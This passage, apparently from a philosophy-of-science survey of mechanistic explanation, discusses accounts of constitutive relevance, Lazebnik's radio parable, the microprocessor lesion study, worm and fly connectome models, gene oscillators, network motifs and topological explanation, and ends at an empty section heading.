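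Woodward objects to calling the sore throat a "common cause" of the alto's quieter voice and the lower total. He thinks we must be able to fix two effects of a common cause independently, and we can't do that with the total and both voices. Baumgartner and Casini reply that their argument does not depend on the term, and that anyone who dislikes the term can say "two-path cause" instead.

More seriously, the theory seems to count sterile effects as constitutively relevant. Suppose the alto wears a small lamp that brightens as she sings louder. Anything that changes her voice also changes the lamp, so the soprano's voice and the lamp together are coupled to the total, and we cannot remove either from that set. The lamp shines during the duet and within the space the duet occupies, which appears to be all Parthood requires. Craver's bottom-up condition would exclude the lamp, because switching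 it off leaves the sound unchanged, but No De-Coupling has no such condition.

Chains cause a similar problem. If every change in AVM's firing makes a difference to the worm's muscles, then the muscles alone may be coupled to the reflex, and Minimality would exclude AVM.

One could try to solve both problems by counting only a cause's direct effects. Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel moved in that direction in 2020. Their revised account tests a part with an intervention that changes the part and the whole at the same moment and directly changes at most one activity at each lower level. Kistler objects that an intervention on a chain directly changes only its first link, so the later links could never pass the test. Even the first link would often fail, because mechanisms usually do several things in parallel. A harsh touch, for instance, excites several of the worm's neurons at once, and many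 channels open in each. He adds that neuroscientists normally change one thing and measure another slightly later, and do not look for two simultaneous effects.

### The regularity account

John Mackie held that what we ordinarily call a cause is an *insufficient* but *non-redundant* part of a condition that is *unnecessary* but *sufficient* for the effect. Mark Couch and Jens Harbecke apply this analysis to constitution. On their view, a component is an insufficient but non-redundant part of a mechanism that is unnecessary but sufficient for the phenomenon.

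A torch with working wiring shines if its battery is charged, its switch is closed and its bulb is intact. The battery is insufficient, because it cannot make the torch shine on its own. It is non-redundant, because the switch and bulb are not enough without it. The three together are sufficient but unnecessary, since a torch could also run on a hand crank. The colour of the case is not a component, because the other conditions are sufficient without it.

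Craver and colleagues find the idea appealing, partly because it allows different mechanisms to produce the same phenomenon. But it concerns *types* of mechanism, whereas causal betweenness relates particular events, and they say nobody has yet shown how to combine the two. Baumgartner and Casini suspect that an account modelled so closely on causation will not give a distinctly non-causal relation.

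The regularity account also has trouble with sterile effects. Suppose that only the neurons performing a task could raise the blood flow in some brain region. Then an increase in blood flow, without any other possible cause, guarantees that those neurons are performing the task. The increase is not sufficient by itself, but it is a necessary part of this sufficient condition, so the account would wrongly count it as a component. Regularity accounts of causation face the same problem, because an effect can indicate its cause as reliably as the cause indicates its effect. The usual remedy is to add information about what causes what, but then regularities alone no longer identify the components.

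### A second kidney and a bottom bracket

Craver and colleagues use two cases to show that a component can fail their test. Both kidneys normally help regulate the concentration of dissolved substances in the blood, but if a surgeon removes one, the other takes over. An inhibition experiment therefore shows no change unless it puts the system under heavy strain. A bicycle's bottom bracket fails the stimulation experiment because nothing the bracket could do would drive the bicycle forward. It also fails the recording experiment because it stays the same while the rider pedals.

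All three accounts can fairly easily count both kidneys as components. On the betweenness account, both qualify because they are at work between the input and the output. On No De-Coupling, if only something that affects both kidneys can change the concentration, then either kidney forms a coupled set without the other, and both are components. If damage to one kidney can sometimes change the concentration, a coupled set needs both, so both are still components. On the regularity account, the left kidney and the rest of the system are sufficient without the right kidney, and the left kidney is non-redundant in that combination. The same is true of the right kidney without the left.

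The accounts differ on the bracket. The regularity account includes it, because the other parts of the bicycle are not sufficient without it. Gravity would qualify for the same reason, so this account must also require that components be parts of the bicycle. Baumgartner and Casini say that No De-Coupling excludes the bracket, because the bracket is a standing condition and shares no causes with the bicycle's movement.

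That verdict assumes that nothing changes the bracket. Baumgartner and Casini themselves say that rust and dust can affect it, and that it influences the movement. If rust stiffens the bracket and the bicycle slows down, the rust looks like a cause of both. They could reply that we can leave out the bracket because rust also slows the spindle, which keeps the set coupled. But then the bracket is excluded for being redundant in that set, not for sharing no causes with the movement.

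| Account | Second kidney | Bottom bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Matched interlevel experiments | no verdict | no verdict |
| Causal betweenness, according to Craver and colleagues | component | component |
| Causal betweenness, read as a path or process | component | not a component |
| No De-Coupling, according to Baumgartner and Casini | component | not a component |
| Regularity account, with parthood added | component | component |

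The disagreement over the bracket is partly about what the word "component" should cover. A bicycle built without the bracket would not work, so the bracket belongs somewhere in the explanation. On Kaiser's view, it could be a component because holding the spindle is an activity, even though nothing changes while it happens. Kistler suggests adding standing conditions to the description of a mechanism as a separate category, alongside entities and activities. This lets us include the bracket without claiming that pedalling acts on it, but we still need a way to decide which standing conditions to mention.

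### Components without an order

Even if one of these accounts sorted every part correctly, we might still not know how the components are organised. Causal betweenness comes closest to specifying this, because it places each component between the input and the output. But the matched experiments test one component at a time. If two neurons, X and Y, both pass, the signal might go from X to Y or from Y to X, and the results would be the same. We could stimulate X and record from Y to find out, but none of the four conditions requires that experiment.

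Kistler's own proposal has a separate step for this. Researchers first use the three kinds of experiment to list the components and build a small causal model for each, showing what affects it and what it affects. They then merge these models into one model of the whole mechanism, using what they know about where and when each activity takes place. His sketch gives more detail on how to decide whether a component belongs in the merged model than on how to arrange the components.

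No De-Coupling gives us an unordered set of components. If the two singers perform a round, in which the alto starts the tune a few bars after the soprano, the components are the same two voices as when they sing it in unison. The regularity account joins its components with "and", so their order makes no difference either. We could add relations to the list, such as "the spindle sits inside the bracket", and ask whether the list is still sufficient without them. That would show that a particular relation matters to the bicycle's movement, but only if someone had thought to list it.

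## Complete inventories that did not explain: the radio, the microprocessor and the worm

When an explanation has gaps, researchers often collect more facts about the parts. Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, doubted that this would work in his field, the study of how cells kill themselves. Researchers were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on the subject, and he thought they understood it less with each new fact. To find out why, he imagined biologists using their methods on a transistor radio, which engineers already understand.

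### A broken radio

The radio has about a hundred components, roughly as many as there are molecules in a fairly complex signalling pathway. Lazebnik's biologists know only that it is a box that should play music. They buy a large supply of identical working radios, open them, and sort the contents by colour, shape and number of legs. Then they remove components one at a time. Someone finds a wire whose loss stops the music, follows it to a long metal rod, and names the rod the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory finds that some radios play without the rod but need a graphite object, and names this the Really Important Component. The two camps argue until someone discovers a switch that determines which component a radio needs.

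An engineer would presumably recognise two aerials and a selector switch. The biologists named each part for how much worse the music sounds without it, not for what the part does. Each camp had also tested the part it favoured with the switch in only one position. As with Baumgartner and Casini's three backgrounds, whether a part passed the test depended on a condition the experimenters were not tracking.

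Eventually the biologists catalogue every component, describe all the connections, and record what happens when they remove any part or combination of parts. This is far more than a parts list, and it is sometimes enough to repair a radio. If one component has turned black and smells of burnt paint, for example, they can replace it. But several components in Lazebnik's radio are adjustable. If the radio is silent because these are badly tuned, the biologists could not tell from the components' appearance or connections.

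An engineer's circuit diagram gives a capacitor's capacitance but not its colour. Such numbers matter because, as in Wimsatt's example of a chain of amplifiers, a limit on one amplifier's output could change the output of the whole chain. Lazebnik adds that engineers draw their diagrams in a standard language, so they can spot a familiar unit, such as an amplifier, in a device they have never seen. He contrasts this with the usual biologist's diagram, which has a favourite protein in the middle and arrows running both ways between it and everything else.

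The story is weak evidence because Lazebnik decides what his biologists find and never lets them measure a voltage. Real biologists, including Hodgkin and Huxley, have measured voltages, and Lazebnik praises biochemists for measuring rates and concentrations. Repair is also an imperfect test of understanding, since someone can replace a burnt part without knowing what it does, and an engineer who understands radios may not have the right spare part. Lazebnik's own radio stayed broken partly because its circuit diagram was lost. Still, the story shows that a catalogue of parts, connections and removals can leave out what each part does and the quantities that determine how much it does.

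Brown (2014) retells the story in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* and says that after tracing the components and drawing the circuit diagram, the engineer has understood the radio. That is plausible for a radio and a trained engineer, but even a complete diagram may not be enough for a more complicated device.

### Three games on one chip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, carried out an experiment like the one Lazebnik had imagined. They used the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in nearly identical form, the Atari games console. Another team had already dissolved the chip's casing, photographed the silicon, and worked out how each of its 3,510 transistors connects to the others. This map is accurate enough to simulate the chip running video games. Jonas and Kording therefore had every part, all the wiring, and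 the rule by which each part works, and they could record from every transistor at once.

They treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as three behaviours of one animal. They lesioned a transistor by forcing its input high, which left it permanently on, then checked whether the system still drew the first frame of the game. Of the lesions, 1,565 made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped only one. (These add up to 3,511, so one of the published figures is presumably off by one.) On average, half of the lesions stopped any given game.

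Jonas and Kording consider it "grossly misleading" to call one of the 186 transistors the *Donkey Kong* transistor just because it stopped only that game. The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers held in two registers (small stores of one byte each). The circuit that adds consists of one-bit adders, each adder of logic gates, and each gate of a few transistors. A transistor in an adder helps with any sum that passes through it, whatever the sum is for. The chip plays *Donkey Kong* instead of *Space Invaders* because of the program in the game's memory, which is not one of the chip's parts.

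Some of these transistors may not even be indispensable. A transistor that is stuck on could jam a wire that other circuits share, and the interference might stop a game that would run perfectly well without that transistor. The lesions are bottom-up experiments, and combining them with the recordings and milder stimulation that Craver and colleagues ask for would exclude some of these cases. The list of relevant transistors would then be more reliable, but someone with that list would still not know that the chip contains adders.

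Other standard methods did little better. Some transistors switched on more often when the most recent pixel had a certain brightness, much as some neurons in the visual system respond more to a certain brightness. But Jonas and Kording knew that none of their five examples was directly related to brightness. A statistical method for detecting influence between regions correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator (the register that holds the results of calculations), but for *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Another method, which reduces the activity of all the transistors to a few underlying patterns, picked up the chip's clock signal. The clock is part of how the chip is organised in time, but finding it does not reveal what the chip does on each tick.

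The simulation contains every activity and connection at the level of transistors, so unlike a parts list, it includes the wiring and timing. The difficulty was the level of description. Nobody can look at thousands of switching transistors and see an instruction being fetched, and the methods did not recover the gates, adders and registers in between. Transistors are real parts with clear boundaries, unlike Franklin-Hall's quarter-neurons, but an explanation of how the chip plays a game also has to group them into larger parts.

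Jonas and Kording themselves raise the obvious objection that a brain is not a processor. Neurons are noisy, work in parallel, and have far more inputs than a transistor, and a healthy brain region can sometimes take over from a damaged one. They reply that most of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, because it is small and deterministic and has only one type of transistor.

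This reply is more convincing for some methods than for others. Jonas and Kording also say that a large mammal's brain is much more specialised than the chip, which sends most of its work through the same few circuits. If so, damaging one part of a brain could reveal more about what that part does than damaging a transistor reveals about what the transistor does.

A second objection is that starting up three commercial games is a poor way to isolate a function, and that it would have been better to have the chip repeat the same sum and see which lesions disrupt it. Jonas and Kording agree that this would have made the lesions more meaningful, but they say that neuroscientists can seldom get an animal to do only one thing at a time. They also say that they could have looked for adders if they had known that processors have them. The study is therefore strongest as evidence against the hope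 that enough data will reveal a mechanism to someone with no idea what to look for. It is weaker evidence against the approach of guessing what a circuit computes and designing a task to test the guess.

### The worm's wiring

Biologists had mapped most of the wiring of the *C. elegans* nervous system decades before they could record from many of its neurons at once. John White and colleagues published their map in 1986, after years of tracing neurons through electron micrographs. They sorted the neurons into 118 classes and recorded about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions (direct electrical connections between cells) and 2,000 connections from neurons to muscles. A major gap remained in the nerve cord along the worm's belly. According to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, people who tried to assemble the whole diagram filled this gap by assuming,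 without justification, that a few reconstructed neurons were typical of the others.

The map was very useful, but nobody could work out the worm's behaviour from it alone. To explain the touch response, Chalfie and colleagues had to kill neurons with a laser as well as study the wiring. A micrograph of a synapse does not show how strong the connection is or how quickly it acts, and it may not even show whether the connection excites or inhibits the next neuron. For example, the neuron AFD can inhibit its neighbour AIY with one transmitter, but it excites AIY overall because it also releases a neuropeptide (a small protein-like messenger). The effect of a connection can also change with experience or with the worm's current state.

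Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how signals travel between neurons. They held worms still and used light to activate one neuron in the head every 30 seconds, while recording the activity of all the others through calcium, which rises when a neuron is active. Using 113 worms, they covered 23,433 ordered pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the possible pairs in the head. By a strict statistical standard, 1,310 of these pairs (6%) were functionally connected: activating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second.

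Pairs of neurons directly connected on the map were more likely to be functionally connected than other pairs. But a large fraction of the directly connected pairs passed a separate test for the absence of a response.

Signals can also take indirect routes, so comparing responses with single synapses is an incomplete test of the map. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the whole network, using the known synapses, signs estimated from gene expression, and common assumptions about how neurons behave. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than guessing the average response every time, the simulation scored below 0. Agreement improved when they chose the strengths and signs that best fitted the measurements, but it was still poor. Wrong guesses about the mapped synapses were therefore probably not the whole problem.

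Neurons can also signal without synapses, by releasing neuropeptides that drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with the right receptor. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in mutants defective in this kind of release and found 53 pairs of neurons that were functionally connected in normal worms but not in the mutants. One pair is the left and right AVD neurons, which belong to the touch circuit. Activating the right AVD neuron made the left one respond, although three of four wiring maps show no connection between them and the fourth shows only a very weak gap junction. The mutants' signals matched the anatomy somewhat better than those of normal worms, as expected if part of the mismatch came from signals that no wiring map records.

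The size of the mismatch is uncertain. The worms were immobilised, and the genetic changes needed for the experiment made them sluggish even when free, crawling at about 0.02 millimetres per second instead of 0.15. The simulation could also be wrong about how neurons behave, but that would not explain the directly connected pairs that showed no response, because they were found without it.

The atlas is not a finished explanation either. It predicted which neurons are active together in an undisturbed worm better than the anatomy did, but each entry combines all the routes from one neuron to another, so it can establish that a signal arrives but not how it got there. The map from the 1980s shows possible routes but not which signals travel along them. It mainly lacked activities and their timing, along with the part of the causal organisation that does not run through synapses.

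Simulations of selected circuits may do better than those of the whole head. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* models a core group of neurons for forward and backward crawling, and compares how signals spread in the model with the measured atlas.

### When the wiring did predict

Results from the fruit fly are more favourable to wiring maps. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated about 127,400 neurons using a wiring map of the fly's brain. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, whose effect decays over time, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. The model took the connections from the map and used each neuron's predicted transmitter to set whether it excites or inhibits others. The only free parameter was the effect of a single synapse on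 the next neuron's voltage.

Activating the model's sugar-sensing neurons always made the motor neuron MN9 fire. In a real fly, MN9 helps extend the proboscis for feeding. When the researchers shuffled the strengths of the connections, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 simulations. The model also predicted that a class of taste neurons that other researchers had linked to attraction would suppress feeding, and experiments on flies confirmed this.

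Of 164 predictions that the researchers could test, 91% agreed with experiment. In 106 of the tests, the question was whether activating a type of neuron makes the fly extend its proboscis. The model was right about 101 of these (95%), but always answering "no" would have been right about 92 (87%), because most types do not have this effect. The better evidence for the model is that it identified 10 of the 14 types that do, with only one false alarm. On the remaining tests, its accuracy was 84%.

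The model's failures also fit what Randi and colleagues found in the worm. It had trouble with a neuron that seems to depend on neuropeptides, and with inhibitory neurons that may work by silencing other inhibitory neurons. Every neuron in the model is silent until excited, so inhibiting one has no effect unless it is already active.

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) supplied some of the missing information by specifying what the circuit is for. They took the wiring of 64 types of visual neuron and used machine learning to set 734 unknown values, such as how quickly each type responds, so that the network could detect motion in videos. They did not train it on any recordings from flies. Together, the network's best versions correctly predicted whether each of 32 types responds more to light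 or to dark, and identified the neurons known to detect the direction of motion.

Networks with the same wiring but random values instead of trained ones still predicted the responses to light and dark well, but they predicted direction poorly. Even wiring and task together can fail to determine the mechanism. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, points out that two groups of the trained networks did the task almost equally well even though one type of neuron preferred opposite directions of motion in the two groups.

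Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, extended Shiu and colleagues' approach, without further tuning, to a network of 172,433 neurons covering both the brain and nerve cord. They then put the network in a simulated body. The simulated fly reached 95% of the odour sources in a set of arenas, but only 18% after the researchers rewired the network at random, keeping each neuron's number of connections and whether it excites or inhibits.

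The wiring supplied only a number for how strongly to approach or avoid the smell. A rule written by the researchers compared the smell on the fly's left and right and computed the turn. When the researchers removed the mushroom body, a region involved in learning about smells, the fly stopped finding the sources in a simpler test arena. Setting the number by hand was enough to make it find them all again. The experiment therefore shows that the wiring can produce a suitable approach signal, but not that it computes the steering.

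Minnick and colleagues also tested 15 pathways with known effects on behaviour, and seven passed outright. One failure was the last step of the escape jump, where gap junctions missing from the map join the real neurons. The signal got through once the researchers added a connection by hand to represent them. Other problems arose because the network was silent at rest. A real fly turns partly by reducing the activity of the legs on one side, which a silent network cannot do.

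Liu's main concern is the comparison between real and shuffled wiring that many of these studies use. Modellers must choose values that the map leaves out, such as how excitable each type of cell is. They often choose values that make the real wiring work and then use the same values for the shuffled wiring, which puts the shuffled wiring at a disadvantage.

Liu reran such comparisons in several models. Some advantages of the real wiring held up under every method, but others did not. Keeping the signals for reward and punishment separate helped learning under every method. In a model of how flies learn about smells, accuracy was 0.09 higher with the real wiring onto the mushroom body's output neurons than with a shuffled version, even when Liu tuned each version separately. When Liu allowed only values consistent with measurements from real flies, accuracy was 0.09 lower with the real wiring.

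The result depended on how much of the activity came from one subtype of cell. The model with the real wiring could not learn at all when that share matched what recordings from flies suggest. Liu takes this to be a fault in the model rather than in the wiring.

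## Patterns of organisation that explain: wiring, timing and network shape

Comparing a fly's real wiring with a shuffled version is a rough test of whether organisation makes a difference, because modellers have to guess so much about the neurons. Simple, identical parts make a cleaner test. An inverter is an electronic component that takes an input of 0 or 1 and outputs the opposite a moment later. We can write the outputs of three inverters as three digits, so that 100 means that only the first outputs a 1.

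We can connect the three inverters in a ring, so that each feeds the next and the third feeds the first, or in a chain, where the first gets its input from outside and that input is held at 1. The table shows the successive states of both circuits from the same starting state, with all three inverters updating together.

| Step | Ring | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 101 | 001 |
| 2 | 001 | 011 |
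| 3 | 011 | 010 |
| 4 | 010 | 010 |
| 5 | 110 | 010 |
| 6 | 100 | 010 |

The ring cycles through six states for as long as the power is on. The chain settles after three steps. If we hold the outside input at 0, it settles at 101 after one step. The ring cannot settle because, in a settled state, each inverter would have to put out the opposite of the one before it. Three reversals turn a 1 into a 0, so the first inverter would have to put out both 1 and 0 at once.

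Swapping two of the inverters makes no difference, since they are identical. The two circuits differ only in their connections, so any explanation of why one oscillates and the other does not must come from how the parts connect.

Timing can matter in the same way. Suppose two inverters feed each other and both start at 0. If they update together, they alternate between 11 and 00 forever. If the first updates slightly before the second, the pair goes to 10 and stays there. The parts and the wiring are the same in both cases. In real circuits one inverter is nearly always a little faster, so the pair settles, and engineers use such pairs to store a bit.

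### A ring of genes

Michael Elowitz and Stanislas Leibler built a biological version of the three-inverter ring in 2000. They gave the bacterium *Escherichia coli* three genes that each code for a repressor, a protein that switches off another gene. The protein LacI represses the gene for TetR, TetR represses the gene for CI, and CI represses the gene for LacI. Another gene, also repressed by TetR, made the cells glow green whenever TetR was scarce.

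Many of the cells grew brighter and dimmer rhythmically, with an average period of 160 minutes and a standard deviation of 40. The cells divided every 50 to 70 minutes, so one cycle lasted more than two generations and daughter cells had to inherit their place in it. None of the three repressors is part of a natural biological clock. The rhythm came from connecting them in a loop. It was much less reliable than the ring of inverters, since Elowitz and Leibler detected it in only about 40% of cells and the period varied from cell to cell.

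### What if the organisation were different?

Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski argued in *How organization explains* (2013) that Craver's mutual manipulability criterion covers only the parts and what they do. They proposed that a phenomenon can also depend on organisation. On their view, an explanation answers a question about what would have happened if something had been different, usually compared with a specific alternative. The three inverters keep changing rather than settling because the third feeds the first. If an outside source fed the first one instead, they would settle.

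One of their cases is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which residents of two groups move house if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. Everyone may be content to live in a mixed area, but each move changes the mix for other people, and the town often ends up with large separate districts. To explain this, we have to know both what the residents prefer and how one household's move affects the next household's choice.

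Ylikoski, in *Causal and constitutive explanation compared*, holds that constitutive explanations explain a system's causal capacities, not particular events or behaviours. The ring's wiring, for example, explains why it can oscillate, but not why it is in state 011 at this moment, which also depends on its starting state and how long it has been running. This view fits less well with Kaiser's claim that a stopped clock has no components of timekeeping, since a ring with the power off is still wired so that it would oscillate if switched on.

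In practice it is hard to change only the organisation. When we turn the ring into a chain, each inverter follows the same rule as before, but its output soon stops changing. The parts keep their capacities (what they would do given each input), but their activities differ. We have also moved a wire, which could reasonably count as a part.

It is harder to change the wiring of a gene circuit without changing its parts. LacI acts on the gene for TetR by binding to a stretch of DNA beside it, so an experimenter has to alter the DNA to rewire the loop. In a control experiment, Elowitz and Leibler disrupted the oscillation with IPTG, a chemical that interferes with LacI's binding to DNA. IPTG weakens one link in the loop by altering what LacI can do.

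There may be no clear answer to how much of a mechanism's behaviour is due to its parts and how much to their organisation. This problem would not arise if every mechanism met Woodward's requirement that its components be independently changeable. Inverters meet it almost perfectly, but in what Wimsatt calls an evolved system, how a part responds may depend on what it is connected to.

### Does organisation pass the tests of relevance?

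In 2019, Carlos Zednik tried to extend mutual manipulability to organisation. He proposed that a feature of a network's shape belongs to the organisation of a mechanism if changing the feature changes the behaviour of the whole, and changing that behaviour changes the feature. The wiring of the inverters meets the first requirement but not the second, because starting or stopping the oscillation does not rewire the circuit. The second is easier to meet in a brain, where activity can strengthen or weaken synapses. Zednik offered only a sufficient condition, so the ring does not refute it, but the condition does not cover one of the clearest cases of organisation making a difference.

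The condition can also include too much. Suppose two networks of neurons can activate each other, and activating either one changes its shape. Changing the shape of the second network can then change how the first oscillates, and changing the first network's oscillation can change the shape of the second. The second network's shape therefore meets the condition for being part of the organisation of the mechanism for the first network's oscillation, even though the second network lies entirely outside the first.

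Wiring, like a bicycle's bottom bracket, can make a difference without changing, so a test that detects only changes between an input and an output will miss it. It seems better to drop the second half of Zednik's condition and ask only whether the phenomenon would be different if the components were organised differently. The resulting condition is close to Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's proposal. It is weaker than mutual manipulability and assumes that we have already identified the components.

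### Explaining by leaving out the parts

The gene circuit and the electronic ring have little in common except their pattern of connections. In *Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms*, Levy and Bechtel (2013) argue that a good explanation sometimes cites only such a pattern. They think mechanists have overemphasised the specific parts of mechanisms and what each one does. To explain how a certain pattern of causal connections behaves, scientists can leave these details out and use tools such as graph theory, the mathematics of networks.

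Their example is research on network motifs, which are small patterns of connection that occur in a network more often than expected by chance. One of the best-known motifs in gene networks is the feed-forward loop. In this loop, gene A switches on gene B, and both act on gene C, so A affects C directly and through B.

Suppose C needs the products of both A and B. When A becomes active, B's product starts to build up, but C stays off until there is enough of it. If B's product has a half-life of 30 minutes, and C needs half of the maximum amount, the delay is 30 minutes, so a signal that activates A for only ten minutes never switches on C. When A becomes inactive, C switches off at once. We don't need to know what the genes are for to work out that the loop filters out brief signals.

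Shmoolik Mangan, Uri Alon and colleagues found this behaviour in the genes that *E. coli* uses to digest the sugar arabinose. The genes switched on after a delay of about 20 minutes but switched off without one. Either of two regulators is enough to switch on the genes for the bacterium's flagella (the filaments it swims with). These genes instead start at once and stay on for about an hour after the signal stops.

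We cannot predict either result from the arrows alone, because both systems have the same arrows. We also need to know whether C requires both inputs or only one. In other feed-forward loops, B represses C instead of activating it, which can speed up C's response. An explanation has to include how the genes' effects combine, but it can leave out what the genes are made of.

This seems to conflict with the idea that a mechanistic explanation improves as we add detail, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Craver and David Kaplan never held that more detail is always better. They require a constitutive explanation to give *some* information about the underlying mechanism, with variables that correspond to components, activities or organisation. The feed-forward loop meets this requirement because each arrow stands for one gene's product acting on another gene.

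Explaining how a motif behaves is also different from explaining why it is common. Ron Milo and colleagues reported in 2002 that the feed-forward loop occurs 40 times in a map of *E. coli*'s gene regulation and about 7 times in randomised versions. Many biologists took this as a sign that natural selection favours the loop. But Yael Artzy-Randrup and colleagues replied in 2004 that the comparison depends on the method of randomisation. In the worm's nervous system, for example, neighbouring neurons are more likely to connect, and this alone can make some patterns common. If they are right, the delay is still a consequence of the wiring, but the number of loops is weaker evidence that the delay is useful.

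### Why a diagram is not enough

Bechtel (2011), in *Mechanism and Biological Explanation*, argues that the basic account of mechanisms, in which parts carry out one operation after another, cannot explain how living things maintain themselves. Living things depend on cycles with positive and negative feedback, which can behave in complicated ways over time.

Bechtel and Abrahamsen's main example is the daily clock of the fruit fly. A gene called *per* produces the protein PER, which builds up, enters the cell's nucleus and inhibits its own gene. The cell then makes less PER, so the level falls and production recovers. We can follow one round of this in our heads, but we cannot tell that way whether the swings will continue or die away. In 1995 the biologist Albert Goldbeter wrote equations for the amounts of PER and its messenger RNA (the copy of the gene from which the cell makes the protein),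 and showed that the swings could continue with a period of about a day. Bechtel and Abrahamsen use the term *dynamic mechanistic explanation* for this combination of experiments, which identify the parts and operations, and a mathematical model, which shows how they behave together.

A simplified model of Elowitz and Leibler's ring of genes shows what the equations add. Let p be the amount of a repressor, and q the amount of the protein that represses its gene. If we measure time and amounts in suitable units,

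dp/dt = α/(1 + qⁿ) − p

The first term is production, where α is the maximum rate and n describes how sharply repression sets in. The second term is decay. The same equation applies to each of the three proteins. All three can stay constant at one shared level, where p(1 + pⁿ) = α. After a small disturbance, the system returns to this level if npⁿ/(1 + pⁿ) is less than 2, and moves away from it and oscillates if it is greater than 2.

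Suppose n = 3. If α = 2, the constant level is p = 1, the quantity is 1.5, and the ring settles. If α = 10, the constant level is about 1.7, the quantity is about 2.5, and the ring keeps oscillating. The two systems have the same genes repressing one another in the same order, so a diagram of boxes and arrows would be identical for both.

Timing also affects whether the ring oscillates. If n = 2, the quantity can never reach 2, so this model always settles. But the model leaves out messenger RNA, which the cell has to make before it can make the protein. If we include this step and assume that the RNA and the protein decay equally fast, the threshold falls from 2 to 4/3, and the ring can oscillate with n = 2. Each gene still represses the same gene as before, but the repression takes longer to have its effect.

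Some philosophers and cognitive scientists have gone further and suggested that equations of this sort can explain behaviour without a mechanism. Their best-known example is a model by Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz (1985). If people wag their two index fingers in opposite phase, like windscreen wipers that keep parallel, and gradually speed up, the fingers suddenly switch to mirroring each other. The model describes this with one equation for the phase difference φ between the fingers:

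dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

Opposite phase is stable only when b/a is greater than 1/4, and the model assumes that this ratio falls as the fingers speed up. The model predicts the switch very well, but φ does not stand for any part of the nervous system. Kaplan and Craver therefore class the model as a description of the phenomenon, not a constitutive explanation of it. The gene ring model is just as dynamical, but it differs in what its symbols stand for. Each variable is the amount of a protein, and each dependence is a repression.

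### Small worlds

Philippe Huneman and Daniel Kostić defend an even more abstract kind of explanation, *topological explanation*, in which the shape of a network explains how a system behaves. A topological property is one that we can define mathematically from the network's nodes and links, such as the average number of links on the shortest route between two nodes. On Kostić's account, roughly, a network's topological property explains an empirical fact if that fact would have been different had the property been different.

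The standard example comes from Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz (1998). Suppose 1,000 people stand in a circle and each knows the five nearest people on either side. Their network is highly clustered, which means that two people who know the same person often know each other (on average, two thirds of such pairs do). But a message passed between acquaintances needs about 50 steps to reach a typical person. If each person instead knows ten people chosen at random, about three steps are enough, but there is hardly any clustering. Watts and Strogatz showed that replacing just a few of the local links with random ones makes the average route much shorter, while the clustering barely changes. They called such networks *small worlds*. The short routes help explain how a disease can spread quickly through a population in which most people mix within their own social groups.

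They also found that the nervous system of *C. elegans* is a small world. Its average route was 2.65 links long, compared with 2.25 in a random network of the same size, and its clustering was 0.28, compared with 0.05. Later researchers used this to explain why signals can spread efficiently through the worm, arguing that they would spread less efficiently if the network were regular or random.

The contrast with a regular network is convincing, but the contrast with a random network is less so, because the worm's routes are slightly longer than they would be in a random one. Any advantage over a random network must come from the clustering, so we would need a measure of efficiency that increases with clustering and a reason to think that this kind of efficiency matters to the worm.

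Results like this are also easy to misapply, because they hold only for the networks studied. Povich and Craver write that routes in modular networks stay short when random attacks remove nodes, citing work from 2000 by Réka Albert and colleagues. But Albert and colleagues compared networks that have a few very highly connected hubs with networks that do not, which is a different contrast. They also found that networks with hubs break apart quickly when an attack targets the hubs.

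### What the links stand for

Craver argued in 2016 that a network model explains how a system works only if it represents a mechanism, with nodes that stand for working parts and links that stand for causal connections. Many networks in brain research do not meet this condition. Their nodes are often regions that researchers marked out partly for convenience, and their links mean only that the activity of two regions is correlated.

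A network drawn from correlations can have the wrong shape. Suppose region A drives region B, B drives region C, and the correlation is 0.8 for both pairs. If the relationships are linear and nothing else connects A to C, the correlation between A and C is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A researcher who draws a link wherever the correlation is above 0.5 will join all three regions in a triangle and conclude that they are highly clustered. But the causal network is a chain with no clustering, and it has no direct link from A to C that an experimenter could cut.

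This objection does not apply to the worm's small-world network, whose nodes are neurons and whose links are synapses and gap junctions. A mechanist can accept the explanation as mechanistic because the nodes are entities, the links are interactions, and the arrangement affects what the whole system does. Defenders of topological explanation, including Kostić, agree about this case and claim only that *some* topological explanations are not mechanistic.

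One of their examples is a study of macaques by Adachi and colleagues (2011). Some pairs of regions in the macaque cortex have correlated activity even though no nerve fibres join them directly. Adachi and colleagues wanted to know why pairs connected only through a third region contribute as much as they do to the correlations across the whole cortex. They compared thousands of simulated networks with a real network of 39 regions. Simulated networks with the same frequency of three-region motifs as the real one accounted for this contribution much better than those that matched it in clustering or other ways.

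According to the defenders, this explanation is not mechanistic because the contribution depends on the total number of motifs, including motifs with no causal connection to the pairs in question. They add that some correlated pairs share only a region that both send signals to, and an effect cannot be responsible for its own causes. They also argue that the explanation uses a property of the whole network to explain something about the regions within it, which is the reverse of a constitutive explanation.

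The second point is not decisive, because two regions that send signals to a common target may also be connected by longer routes. The third is stronger and probably shows that this is not a standard constitutive explanation. But the example does not count against Craver's condition on links, because the links in the explanatory network are nerve fibres, which carry signals, and correlations appear only in what the study explains.

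### Where the disagreement remains

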